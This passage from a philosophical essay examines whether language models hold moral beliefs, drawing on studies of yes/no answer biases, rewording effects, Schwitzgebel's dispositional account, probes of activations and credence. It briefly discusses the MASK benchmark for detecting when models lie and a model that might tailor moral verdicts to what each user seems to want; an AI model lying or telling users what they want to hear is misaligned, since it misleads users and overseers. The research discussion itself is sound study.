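In the first version of his paper, Huang found a substantial lean towards "no" only in Claude models. For a Claude Sonnet model the lean was −0.32, with −0.18 from position and −0.14 from the word. For Claude Haiku it was −0.86, with −0.33 from position and −0.53 from the word. For GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models it was close to zero. When letters replaced the words, no frontier model clearly leaned towards either verdict. Huang concluded that the bias arises when a model turns its judgment into a "yes" or "no", and that the judgment itself does not change.

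The numerical ratings support this. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Huang added in a later and larger version of the study, had a lean of −0.91 when it answered without reasoning and "yes" came first. It said "no" about 95% of the time, whether the question was about approving or opposing. (This figure rests on less than half of the planned sets of answers, because many answers did not fit the required format.) By contrast, its ratings depended little on the form of the question. It rated a Robin Hood dilemma at −0.95, firmly on the side of the moral rule, and a dilemma about killing a tyrant at +0.54, in favour of the act. The yes-or-no answers alone would suggest that the model had no view on any of the dilemmas.

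Huang also asked the models to say in their own words what they would do. Of 23,035 replies, 97.5 percent committed to one course of action. Two other models sorted the replies and never assigned the same reply to opposite courses. The typical correlation between these decisions and the ratings was 0.87, so the models could decide without the bias when they did not have to answer "yes" or "no".

Written reasoning reduced some of the habits. Letting Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason moved its lean about 0.7 closer to zero. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning almost eliminated the effect of position, but the effect of the word remained.

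### Does this overturn the earlier interpretation?

One objection to Huang's method is that approving and opposing are not exact opposites, since someone who is neutral about an act can truthfully answer "no" to both questions. But neutrality does not explain the results well, because the models nearly always took a side when they answered freely. It also does not explain why the word strongly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers and had almost no effect on GPT-5.4-mini's, when both models rated almost every dilemma near the midpoint.

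The roommate questions allow no neutral answer, since a person either leaves the call or stays. Huang repeated the experiment on three models with whole questions reversed in this way. The lean towards "no" grew from −0.74 to −0.94 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and from −0.91 to −0.96 in Claude Sonnet 4.5. So some newer models still show the effect that Cheung and colleagues reported, and the milder verb change had made it look smaller than it was.

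The larger study also weakened the claim that models favour neither verdict. GPT-5.6-Luna, run without reasoning, had looked almost free of bias when it answered "yes" or "no". When it answered with letters, it leaned by +0.42 towards whichever letter stood for "yes". Huang's figures imply that it chose that letter in about 57 percent of answers about approving and 85 percent of answers about opposing. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, a tendency to affirm whatever the question asks. When Huang reversed whole questions, the lean shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13, too little to distinguish from zero, and a bias towards the word "no" appeared instead. How much of a bias is attributed to the word rather than the verdict therefore depends on how the researcher reverses the question.

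Huang's results therefore suggest that two conflicting "no" answers, like those Cheung and colleagues found, do not show that a model holds conflicting moral judgments, since the same model may rate the case consistently. He did not test the four models in the original study, so their answers may have had another cause. The practical warning still applies, because a user who asks a yes-or-no question gets the biased answer and never sees the rating. Huang's results also do not undermine the finding of omission bias, since his decomposition does not test whether models favour inaction.

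### Rewordings that change the case

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, deliberately changed the content of moral dilemmas. They took 302 of the ambiguous dilemmas that Scherrer and colleagues had used and had GPT-4o write as many as three variants of each. One variant stated the benefit of breaking a moral rule, such as preventing greater loss of life. Another vividly described the suffering that breaking the rule would relieve. A third replaced strangers with people close to the agent, for example "your family" instead of "hostages". They put each version to 22 models 60 times, using three forms of the question and both orders of the options, so that most biases from wording and option order would cancel out.

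In most cases, the variants made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the act that broke the rule. Nearly all the models moved in this direction, whereas they would probably have moved in different directions if the variants had merely disturbed them. Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. The people moved in the same direction as the models, by 12 points when the victims were close to them, 11 points for vivid suffering and 8 points for stated benefits. Most models, by contrast, responded most to the stated benefits.

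Different verdicts on hostages and on one's own family do not contradict each other. Many people think we owe more to our families than to strangers. Someone who disagrees can say that the verdict should stay the same, but not that the two cases pose the same question. The other variants are harder to classify. If a reader could already infer the benefit from the original story, stating it adds only emphasis. A vivid description of screams may lead a judge to give suffering the weight it deserves, or too much.

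Sauter and Schirmer call all three factors morally relevant because they change people's judgments. But that doesn't settle whether a verdict should depend on them. Omission bias also changes people's judgments, and Cheung and colleagues count it as a bias. A better test is whether someone could cite the difference between the two versions as a reason for the different verdicts. "They are my family" passes this test, but "you described it more vividly" passes only if the description revealed something new.

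Changing the narrator, which flipped about a quarter of verdicts in the Reddit study, is a mixed case. Retelling "I shouted at my sister" as "the main person shouted at his sister" doesn't change the act or whether it was wrong. But the narrator can be evidence about what happened, because a person describing his own quarrel may leave out whatever makes him look bad. A careful judge may therefore trust his account less than a bystander's.

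A judge with that reason would blame first-person narrators more than third-person ones, especially when the verdict depends on the narrator's word. The difference should disappear if the prompt says the account is accurate and complete. Flips that go in both directions, or that persist after the prompt says this, are more likely to be noise.

### Conflicting sentences without a failure of reasoning

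In "A Puzzle about Belief" (1979), the philosopher Saul Kripke describes Pierre, who grows up in France speaking only French. Pierre has heard of a city called Londres and sincerely says "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). Later he moves to an unattractive part of London and learns English from his neighbours, without using a dictionary. He now says "London is not pretty". He never finds out that Londres is the city he lives in, so he still accepts the French sentence.

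Kripke uses two principles to infer what Pierre believes from what he says. The first is that a competent speaker who sincerely and on reflection accepts a sentence believes what it expresses. The second is that the translation of a true sentence is also true. Together they imply that Pierre believes that London is pretty and believes that London is not pretty. One of these beliefs must be false, but Pierre could not discover that by logic alone, because he lacks a fact about geography. Kripke did not solve the puzzle, but concluded that our ordinary practice of reporting beliefs breaks down in such cases.

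The puzzle can also arise in a single language. Kripke's other character, Peter, hears of a pianist called Paderewski and a statesman called Paderewski, and does not realise they are the same man. Since he doubts that politicians are musical, he accepts both "Paderewski had musical talent" and "Paderewski had no musical talent".

Kripke's first principle applies only to sincere and reflective acceptance. A "no" that a model gives because "no" was the last option listed does not qualify, so the puzzle arises only for verdicts that have passed the checks for habit.

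Suppose a model's verdicts have passed the earlier checks, and it calls an act permissible in one conversation and wrong in another. Pierre contradicts himself because he doesn't know that "Londres" and "London" name the same city. But a permissible act, in the usual sense, is one that is not wrong, and anyone who knows English well can work this out. A model that states this when asked has the relevant information, so ignorance seems a much weaker excuse for its inconsistency than for Pierre's.

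But being able to state an equivalence is different from using it. A person who knows that 18:00 is 6 p.m. may still accept two invitations for the same time, one written each way. Similarly, when a model answers one phrasing in a new conversation, its prompt doesn't include the other phrasing for comparison. Its conflicting answers would then be a lapse like the double booking. Pierre's conflicting beliefs were not a lapse, because he could not have found his mistake by thinking harder.

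A researcher could test for such a lapse by asking both questions in one conversation and then asking whether the answers are compatible. If the model corrects one of them, it had probably failed to compare them before. If the answers agree without the researcher asking about compatibility, that would be weaker evidence, because the model may just be matching its second answer to its first. Varying the order of the questions would help to show whether it is.

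Pierre's excuse is more plausible when seeing that two sentences conflict requires ethics as well as English. "The lie breaks a universal duty" and "a kind person would tell the lie" conflict only if a kind person would never break such a duty. A model, like a person, might accept both sentences because it has not settled whether that is true.

### The two questions about the lie

The invented model answered "yes" to "Is it permissible to lie?" in 88 of 100 draws and "yes" to "Would it be wrong to lie?" in 73 of 100. The shares add up to 161 percent, and the excess over 100 percent is a lean of 0.61 towards "yes". The difference between the shares is a stance of only +0.15 in favour of lying being permissible.

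Replacing "yes" and "no" with letters, and reversing the letters in half of the prompts, would show whether the word causes the shift between the phrasings. If it causes the whole shift, removing it would leave only the underlying lean of 0.5 towards "permissible". Both phrasings would then produce "permissible" in about 62 of 100 draws, and a single degree of confidence could explain both. Two draws from the same phrasing would still disagree 47 percent of the time.

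If the gap remained with letters, the model might be answering yes to whatever it is asked. The researcher could test this by reversing the original questions, asking "Is it impermissible to lie?" and "Would it be all right to lie?" A model that does this would still mostly choose the letter for "yes".

The two phrasings may also differ in meaning. "Would it be wrong?" can mean "Is there anything wrong with it?", and someone may think the lie wrongs the friend in one respect but is permissible on balance. That person can consistently answer "yes" to both questions. Adding "all things considered" to both phrasings would remove this ambiguity. If the verdicts then agreed, the original ones were answers to different questions.

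If the verdicts still conflicted, the researcher could ask both questions in one conversation, along with whether a permissible act can be wrong. If the model answered "no" but still called the lie both permissible and wrong all things considered, it would be contradicting itself, and Pierre's excuse would not apply.

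## Belief as a pattern of dispositions

A model that calls the lie to the dying friend both permissible and wrong might hold two contradictory beliefs or none, depending on what a belief is. Some philosophers think that a belief is a pattern in how someone speaks, acts, reasons and feels. Others think that it is whatever best makes sense of someone's behaviour, or a piece of information stored in the mind. Inconsistent answers are strong evidence against belief on some of these views and weak evidence on others.

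### Beer in the fridge

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2002) argues that to believe something is just to match closely enough the cluster of dispositions that people associate with that belief. A disposition is a tendency that appears under the right conditions, as salt dissolves when someone puts it in water. For example, someone who believes there is beer in the fridge tends to say so when asked, to go to the fridge when she wants a beer, to feel surprised if she finds none, and to conclude that there is beer in the house. Some of these dispositions are to behave in certain ways, some to have certain experiences, and some to make inferences. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief.

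Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. A hot-tempered person responds angrily to small provocations, cools off slowly, and so on. Something in the brain makes him that way, but being hot-tempered means having this pattern, whatever produces it.

The dispositions hold only if other things are equal. Joe may believe that there is beer in his fridge and still not offer any to a guest, because he is stingy or because speaking would set off a bomb. These circumstances excuse his departure from the usual pattern, so he still counts as believing. But if Joe denies having beer, and he is not lying, under pressure or misunderstanding the question, we would naturally conclude that he doesn't realise it is there. Schwitzgebel doubts that any exact rule separates excused from unexcused departures. He suggests weighing how widely the rest of the pattern is likely to fail and how much those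 failures matter in the circumstances where they occur.

These considerations also help with language models. In Huang's experiments, a habit of saying "no" distorted Claude Sonnet 4.5's yes-or-no answers but not its ratings. If the yes-or-no format disturbs only those answers, the departure from the pattern of dispositions is limited, like Joe's failure to answer a guest whose language he doesn't understand.

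The random choice of tokens is a less convincing excuse for inconsistent answers, because it differs from a slip of the tongue, which happens between a person's judgment and his words. A person who misspeaks usually corrects himself or carries on as if he had said the right word. When the program happens to draw "wrong", the model computes everything that follows from a text containing that word, so it may go on to explain why the lie is wrong and carry the accident into the rest of the conversation.

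### Belief without the experience

Schwitzgebel's account gives conscious experience a central place, so a system with no experiences could at best be a borderline believer. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, he expects people to disagree for a long time about whether AI systems are conscious. To talk about them in the meantime, he defines belief*, which requires the right behaviour and inferences but no experience. A language model might have the belief* that P if it meets five conditions:

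1. It consistently states P, or something similar, when someone asks it directly.
2. It frequently states P when P is relevant to something else it is writing.
3. It rarely denies P, claims not to know whether P is true, or denies anything that plainly follows from P and its other beliefs*.
4. When P and its other beliefs* plainly imply Q, and Q matters to what it is about to write, it commonly states Q or enters a state that makes it more likely to state Q later.
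5. These dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against P.

Schwitzgebel leaves "consistently", "rarely" and "fairly stable" vague on purpose, because the words people use for personality traits and human beliefs are vague in the same way.

He denies that the models he tried generally met these conditions. When he asked ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles are better than eggs, it sometimes chose waffles, sometimes chose eggs, and sometimes refused to choose unless pressed, and it also reversed itself. In March 2025, he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first named iron and gave its atomic number as 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27 and concluded that the answer was cobalt.

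ChatGPT's answers about waffles conflicted mainly from one occasion to another, while Claude contradicted itself within a few lines of a single reply. Both examples come from informal trials of models from early 2025, and Schwitzgebel gives no counts. He also says the situation is changing fast.

He makes an exception for common knowledge. Models state very reliably that Paris is the capital of France, and they use the fact when they reason about other things. He thinks this is probably enough for belief*, since human believers are far from perfectly consistent too. In practice, it is hard to tell where a model's beliefs* end and its "wobbly responding" begins, and he expects no sharp line.

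### The lie and a clear case

Let P be the claim that the lie to the dying friend is permissible. The invented model affirms P in 88 of 100 answers to one phrasing and 27 of 100 to the other, so it does not affirm P consistently when asked directly. It denies P in the other 85 of the 200 answers, so its denials are not rare. Its verdict also changes with the phrasing, which is not evidence about the lie. The model therefore fails the first, third and fifth conditions. It does no better with the opposite claim, that the lie is wrong, which it denies in 115 of the 200 answers.

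The other two conditions concern what the model writes when nobody asks for a verdict, so the verdicts do not settle them. To test the second, a researcher could ask the model for a letter of advice to hospice volunteers and check whether the letter treats such lies as acceptable. To test the fourth, she could ask the model whether someone who told the lie owes anybody an apology. If the lie was permissible and harmed no one, the answer should normally be no.

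A tendency to answer "yes" may explain the whole shift between phrasings. But even without that tendency, the model would call the lie permissible in only about 62 of 100 answers, so its answers would still be inconsistent.

The model may still have a belief* about something close to P. It might write in nearly every answer that there is a strong case for the lie and a serious objection to it, and vary only its verdict. It could then meet all five conditions for the claim that the case is difficult, but not for either verdict. A researcher who recorded only the verdicts would miss this belief*.

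Setting fire to a cat for fun is a clear moral case, and a question about it is a fairer test if it describes the act plainly. Calling the act "gratuitous cruelty" would make the question too easy, because both words already condemn the act, and a model could answer correctly just by knowing how people use them.

The available evidence concerns direct questions. Scherrer and colleagues, for example, found that models gave mostly steady answers in unambiguous scenarios. Testing the remaining conditions requires other kinds of prompt. A researcher could ask the model to review a story in which boys burn a cat, and see whether it treats the act as wrong without being asked. She could also ask whether a man who paid the boys did anything wrong, then repeat both prompts with a different narrator and order of options.

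A current model would very probably pass, as models do with Paris. But a model that follows the order of the options even in clear cases, as a few older ones did, would fail. Whether a model has moral beliefs* therefore depends on the model and the moral question.

### In-between belief

Someone can have much, but not all, of the pattern typical of a belief. In another of Schwitzgebel's examples, Joe knows that his fridge is full of Budweiser but does not think that Budweiser is a type of beer. If a guest asked for beer, he would presumably say that he had none. It is not quite right to say either that he believes there is beer in his fridge or that he doesn't. Schwitzgebel calls this an in-between case, and thinks the best one can do is describe which dispositions Joe has and which he lacks. His other examples involve self-deception, forgetting and gradual learning. Moore (2023), who criticizes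 the account in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, says that Schwitzgebel's main argument for it is that it can explain such cases.

In a draft of *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) discusses a moral case of in-between belief, in which people sincerely say that the races are intellectually equal but often act and react as if they were not. He concludes that these people neither quite believe in equality nor quite fail to, since their sincere judgment is only one part of the pattern of dispositions.

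Describing such a person as 60 percent confident leaves out which situations produce which response. Someone who was 60 percent confident would hedge when asked and act cautiously in most situations. The person in the example doesn't hedge, and his reactions may be just as definite in the other direction. Some in-between cases may still be degrees of belief. For example, a man who has half forgotten the name of a street may simply be unsure of it.

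In-between belief is therefore a fourth possible answer, besides unsafe belief, credence and no belief. Someone with an unsafe belief has the whole pattern of dispositions, though the belief could easily have been false. Someone with a credence shows about the same confidence wherever the question comes up. Someone with no belief has little or none of the pattern. Someone with an in-between belief has a substantial part of the pattern, and an observer can say where it stops.

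Suppose the invented model also advises hospice volunteers that such lies are acceptable and never blames the liar when it summarises a story. It would then have most of the dispositions in the pattern for "permissible", with exceptions mainly when a question contains the word "wrong". Saying that it believes* the lie is permissible would mislead a user who asks whether the lie would be wrong, while saying that it has no belief* would mislead the hospice volunteers. An accurate description needs to cover what the model does in each situation.

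A lack of consciousness could also make a model an in-between believer. If language models have no experiences, they lack part of the pattern for every belief in Schwitzgebel's full sense, including the belief that Paris is the capital of France. That part would be missing equally for the lie, the cat and Paris, so its absence cannot explain why a model's verdicts are steady on one and unsteady on another.

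### From unstable verdicts to no belief

The five conditions suggest an argument that models have no beliefs* on many moral questions:

1. A model believes* that an act is permissible only if it treats the act as permissible stably, across situations that give it no reason to change its verdict.
2. On many moral questions, models change their verdicts between such situations.
3. Nothing excuses these changes.
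4. On those questions, therefore, models have no moral beliefs*.

The measurements support the second premise only for some questions, since verdicts on everyday quarrels were much less steady than verdicts on textbook cases. The argument may apply to contested quarrels, but it does not show that models lack moral beliefs* in general.

The third premise needs checking case by case. Two verdicts don't conflict if the questions differ in content, and when they do conflict, a habit in how the model answers can excuse the conflict.

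The conclusion doesn't follow from the three premises, even if they are all true. They show only that a model lacks the full pattern of dispositions, as Joe does in the Budweiser example. To show that the model has no belief*, someone would have to show that it has little of the pattern. This is most plausible for a model whose answers simply follow the order of the options, because nothing it does then depends on the act in question.

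The first premise raises the question of how much stability a belief needs. If a belief requires the same verdict every time, people have few beliefs about contested matters. If a bare majority is enough, the invented model without its habit believes* that the lie is permissible, even though it would tell 38 users in 100 that the lie is wrong. Schwitzgebel advises attributing a belief* when doing so is good enough for the purpose at hand. Giving the same verdict 88 percent of the time may be good enough for someone guessing the next answer to the same phrasing, but not for a company using the model to screen thousands of cases, since 12 in every 100 identical cases would get the opposite verdict.

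Another question is how long a belief has to last. A man might decide before lunch that it is permissible to lie to his friend and after lunch that it is wrong, without learning anything new. He plausibly had two short-lived beliefs, because before lunch he was ready to tell the lie and defend it, and afterwards he was not. A model that gives opposite verdicts on the same prompt on Monday and Tuesday is different, because nothing about it changed in between. On both days, it was disposed to answer "permissible" about 88 times in 100 and "wrong" about 12 times in 100.

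On a dispositional account, the model did not change its mind. That mixed tendency, together with the rest of its dispositions, amounts to a belief* that the lie is permissible either on both days or on neither. A belief that appears in one conversation and is gone in the next would have to belong to something that exists only as long as the conversation, such as the model together with the conversation's text.

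### A benchmark that has to draw the line

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had to turn these vague standards into a definite rule for *The MASK Benchmark*, which tests whether language models lie. Lying means stating something one believes to be false, so they needed a way to establish what a model believes. They wrote 1,500 examples, most of them about checkable facts, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. In each example, a prompt gives the model a reason to state a falsehood.

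Ren and colleagues also ask the model about the fact neutrally, three times, to find its belief. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions about related details. A second language model classifies each answer by the side it takes, if any. A reply such as "some people say" counts as taking no side. If the answers conflict, or the model lacks the relevant knowledge, they record "no belief" and do not count the model as lying. Larger models passed the consistency checks more often, which Ren and colleagues take as support for studying beliefs in language models at all.

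Ren and colleagues left out subjective and widely debated propositions, so MASK says nothing directly about moral beliefs. But it is easy to work out how the invented model would fare under a similar rule. If each answer to phrasing A is "permissible" with probability 0.88, three answers agree with probability

0.88³ + 0.12³ = 0.68.

About two tests in three would indicate that the model has a belief, nearly always that the lie is permissible. With phrasing B, three answers agree with probability 0.27³ + 0.73³ = 0.41, nearly always on "wrong". The test could therefore indicate that the same model believes the lie is permissible, believes it is wrong, or has no belief, depending on the wording and on chance.

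The rule is much stricter when the question is reworded than when it is only repeated. With three answers to phrasing A and two to phrasing B, all five agree only about 5 percent of the time. Rewording also reveals habits that repetition does not, such as always answering "no".

Even the three repeats are hard for an unsteady model to pass, because it must give the same answer in more than 98 of 100 draws to pass 95 percent of the time. On the Reddit posts, three repeats were unanimous 92 percent of the time, so under a rule based on repetition alone, those models would count as having beliefs about most of the quarrels. Many of the same verdicts would change if the researcher changed the narrator or rearranged the instructions.

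The label "no belief" also covers several conditions that philosophers distinguish. It applies to a model that knows nothing about the matter, one with a credence near one half, and one with an in-between belief. Grouping these together is harmless in a test for lying, where it is cautious not to accuse a model whose belief is unclear. But a model with this label may still have some of the dispositions that make up a belief.

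### Belief as what predicts behaviour

The philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett held versions of interpretationism, the view that a system has the beliefs that the best interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it, given its surroundings. To find out whether a chess program believes that its queen is in danger, an interpretationist asks whether assuming that it does helps to explain and predict its moves.

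In the lie example, a habit of saying "yes" predicts the model's 200 answers much better than a belief about the lie does. An observer who assumes that the model believes the lie is permissible would predict "permissible" every time and be right 115 times. If she assumed that it believes the lie is wrong, she would be right 85 times. If she ignored the lie and predicted that the model would say "yes" to whatever it was asked, she would be right 161 times. An interpretationist therefore has little reason to attribute either belief to the model based on these answers.

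More evidence of the model's behaviour could change that result. If its letters and summaries also treated the lie as permissible, the belief would explain them better than the habit of saying "yes", which would not explain them at all. An interpretationist might then attribute the belief and treat the yes-or-no answers as an isolated exception, much as Schwitzgebel would treat an excused departure from the pattern.

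Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply both this view and its main rival to language models. They argue that the models have internal representations according to each of the leading philosophical theories of representation. They are less sure that models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. One crucial question, they say, is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the model pursuing goals. Models' behaviour in games suggests that they might be, but Goldstein and Levinstein call the evidence inconclusive.

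The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids the question of whether these are real beliefs. He says a system has a quasi-belief that P if its behaviour is interpretable as that of something that believes P. Interpretationists define belief in the same way, but Chalmers is only defining a new term, so someone can accept that a model has quasi-beliefs and still deny that it has beliefs. Like belief*, quasi-belief leaves consciousness aside, but it depends on how an interpreter would make sense of the behaviour as a whole, while belief* depends on a list of dispositions.

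Chalmers considers the objection that language models behave too unstably to have even quasi-beliefs. He replies that a core of consistency is enough for interpretation to succeed. A model may be too inconsistent to have quasi-beliefs in some domains and still have them in others. This is a good answer to the argument that a few contradictions show that models believe nothing at all. But it doesn't establish that a model has a quasi-belief about the lie, because we would first need to know whether its verdict on the lie belongs to the consistent core.

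Both terms could mislead users about how a model will answer moral questions. A user who learns that a friend believes white lies are permissible can make a fair guess at what the friend thinks of a surprise party or a flattering reference. The same guess about a model may fail, since its verdict on one lie may depend on wording that doesn't affect its verdict on another. An asterisk or a "quasi-" indicates that the model may lack experiences, but not that the pattern may extend to fewer cases than it would in a person.

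### Looking for the belief inside the model

Representationalists think that a belief is a piece of information stored in the mind and that behaviour is only evidence of it. The philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum argued in 2018 that a scientific account of belief has to describe these internal states. On their view, someone could hold a steady belief and still answer inconsistently, because nerves, habits or a confusing question may keep him from saying what he believes. A representationalist can therefore reject the premise that belief requires stable answers.

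Schwitzgebel replies that whether something has a belief should not depend on details of human brains. He imagines an alien whose insides differ from ours as much as possible, but who recoils from plaid dungarees, would buy a pair only as a joke, and thinks less of anyone who wears them. He suggests that most people would say the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous. He also allows for beliefs that don't show in behaviour, such as those of someone who is paralysed, because he treats the paralysis as an excuse for not showing them. The real disagreement is over a stored item that would make no difference to speech, inference or experience in any circumstances, which a representationalist could call a belief and Schwitzgebel would not.

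Researchers can examine a language model's internal states. As the model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. Researchers train a separate program, called a probe, to read some property of the text from the activations alone. *Understanding Large Language Models*, an overview from July 2026, describes a probe that used one layer of a small model, Llama-3-8B, to tell clearly true statements from clearly false ones with 94 percent accuracy. The overview concludes that when a model gives a wrong answer, an earlier layer has sometimes represented the truth. A representationalist would expect this kind of gap between inner state and answer.

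A probe that separates true from false may still not have found a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria, which an inner state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state is mostly correct on matters where one would expect the model to know the truth.
- Coherence: it follows logic or the rules of probability, at least roughly, and it stays the same when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning.
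- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it to produce its output, so that altering it changes what the model writes.

Each criterion rules out some non-beliefs that meet the others. Herrmann and Levinstein tested an early probe that had looked accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, which showed that it had not been detecting truth. Coherence alone is also too weak a test, because other properties of a sentence, such as whether most Westerners believe it, can be just as coherent.

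Schwitzgebel takes unsteady behaviour as a reason to deny that a model has a belief*. Herrmann and Levinstein instead take it as a reason to look inside the model, because they doubt that anyone could find its stable beliefs from its behaviour alone. They also leave open whether a model's beliefs have to be stable over time.

Their approach separates variation between repeated draws from variation between phrasings. Chance enters only when the program picks a token, so before the model writes its first word, its activations are practically the same in all 100 draws of phrasing A. A probe applied at that point would give the same reading every time, even though the model would go on to answer "wrong" in 12 of the draws. Variation between repeated draws therefore does not show that this inner state is unstable. Phrasing B produces different activations, so a probe might give a different reading.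 If it did, and the two phrasings meant the same thing, the state would fail the test of coherence.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four criteria to several models. They probed both the main stream of activations and single attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Large models did well on accuracy. Pushing the activations in the direction the probes found reliably changed the models' behaviour, which is evidence of use. Probes trained on varied material found directions that held across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. They conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts. But coherence, the weakest result, is the criterion that matters most for conflicting verdicts, because a state that changes with the wording cannot be a stable belief underlying the inconsistent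 answers.

A probe's results also depend on its design. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a study of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, one kind of probe predicted the model's final answers to multiple-choice questions with 88 percent accuracy. A simpler linear probe was 32 percent accurate, barely better than the 28 percent of a control probe trained on random labels. A researcher who had tried only the linear probe might have concluded that the model's activations did not encode the answer. Even an accurate prediction of the final answer is not by itself evidence of a lasting belief, because the same probe might predict the opposite verdict just as well if another run of reasoning led to it.

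Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that probes cannot establish whether a model has beliefs without evidence from behaviour. Their main example is acceptance, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on without necessarily believing it. A lawyer may accept her client's innocence for the length of a trial. Like a belief, an accepted claim guides action, applies across subjects and has to be roughly coherent, so it could meet much the same criteria. But belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, while acceptance changes with what is at stake. A researcher therefore has to vary the context and the stakes and observe the model's behaviour to tell the two apart.

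The same problem arises with fragmented belief, in which different contexts bring out different beliefs in the same person. A model might treat the same lie as permissible when a hospice chaplain asks and as wrong when a compliance officer does. A probe could give a clear reading in each conversation without showing whether the model has two beliefs, accepts a different assumption for each user, or adapts its answer to what each seems to want. Friedman and Duede don't reject probes, but they think researchers should first observe the model across many kinds of conversation and use those observations to decide what to look for inside it.

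These probes looked for truth or for the answer to a multiple-choice question, not for moral judgments. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that researchers can train a probe only on statements whose truth they already know, which rules out contested claims about subjects such as free will or Keynesian economics. A moral probe would face the same difficulty, so researchers would have to train it on clear cases, such as burning a cat for fun and helping a lost child, and then apply it to the lie.

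If the probe's reading for the lie stayed the same under both phrasings while the verdicts changed, that would support a steady moral belief behind the answers. Researchers could then shift the activations in the opposite direction and check whether the verdicts, letters of advice and story reviews all changed together. If the reading changed with the phrasing, there would be no such steady state behind the answers, or at least none this probe could detect.

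Even a steady reading would be ambiguous. In clear cases, the wrong act is usually also one that most people condemn, the law forbids and writers describe in unpleasant words. A probe might have learned to detect any of these features. To separate them, the researchers would need acts that are wrong but widely accepted, or wrong but legal, and people disagree about which acts those are. Without such cases, a probe could give the same steady reading for a model that judges the lie wrong and for one that only represents what most people would say about it.

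## Degree of belief

Someone can think the lie to the dying friend is probably permissible without being sure. Philosophers call this degree of belief a credence and usually write it as a number from 0 (certain that the claim is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). If a language model has a credence near 0.5, that one unchanged credence could produce conflicting verdicts, so the verdicts need not come from conflicting beliefs.

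### Credence and outright belief

Outright belief has no degrees, since someone either takes the lie to be permissible or does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* compares two proposals for how outright belief relates to credence. The Lockean thesis holds that a person should believe a claim if and only if her credence in it is above a threshold. The rival proposal is that she should believe it if and only if she thinks it more likely true than false. If her credence that the lie is permissible is 0.6, she should believe that it is on the rival proposal, but not on a Lockean view with a threshold of 0.9.

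On either proposal, a model with a credence of 0.97 should also have the belief, so "it has a credence" and "it has a belief" are alternative descriptions only when the credence is in the middle of the range. Both proposals concern what a rational person should believe, so they do not guarantee that a person or a model with a high credence has the dispositions typical of a believer.

The Lockean thesis allows some inconsistency. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.95 in each of 100 unrelated verdicts, and the threshold for belief is 0.9. The model should believe every verdict, but the chance that all 100 are true is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent, so it should also believe that at least one is false. Some philosophers count this against the thesis. However, the thesis never allows the model to believe both that the lie is permissible and that it is wrong, because coherent credences in the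 two add up to at most 1 and so cannot both be above a threshold of one half or more.

### Is the credence 0.88?

The simplest way to find a model's credence would be to count its answers. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes how researchers do this for facts. If a model names David Fincher in 95 of 100 separate answers to the question of who directed *Fight Club*, researchers infer that it is about 95 percent confident in that answer. By the same reasoning, a model that calls the lie permissible in 88 of 100 answers has a credence of 0.88 that the lie is permissible.

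One problem is that the frequency depends on settings outside the model. The scores that produce 88 percent at a temperature of 1 produce 98 percent at 0.5, but changing the temperature does not make the model more confident. Keeling and Street raise the same problem for top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold p. With p at 0.8, "permissible" passes the threshold by itself under phrasing A, so the model gives that answer every time. Under phrasing B, "wrong" has only 73 percent, so the model can still give either answer. The frequency of "permissible" is now 100 percent under A and 27 percent under B, although the model's scores have not changed.

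As a partial remedy, Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, as in training, and leaving no tokens out. This removes the distortion, but they point out that it gives no positive reason to think frequencies reflect confidence. The 88 percent might instead reflect how often people give a lenient answer to such a question, since a model first learns to predict human writing. Companies then train the model further to give the kinds of answer they want, which changes the probabilities again. Nothing in this process obviously makes the frequency match a credence.

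A rational agent would not answer in proportion to its credence. Suppose a judge has a credence of 0.6 that each of many acts is permissible, and 60 percent of them are. She is right 60 percent of the time if she always answers "permissible", but only 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) if she gives that answer in a random 60 percent of cases. A model that gives the same verdict 100 times out of 100 may therefore have a credence only slightly above one half.

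Counting also produces two different credences for the lie, 0.88 from phrasing A and 0.27 from phrasing B. Reading the token probabilities directly does not avoid this, because any rule for turning them into a credence would have to favour one wording of the question over others that mean the same. Keeling and Street consider one such rule, equating the credence with the probability of the token "Yes", but "sure" and "absolutely" are affirmative answers too. A researcher could divide the total probability of the affirmative tokens by that of the affirmative and negative tokens combined, but this would leave out "probably" and "perhaps", which also express a view. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to turn a 70 percent probability of "Yes" and a 12 percent probability of "probably" into one number.

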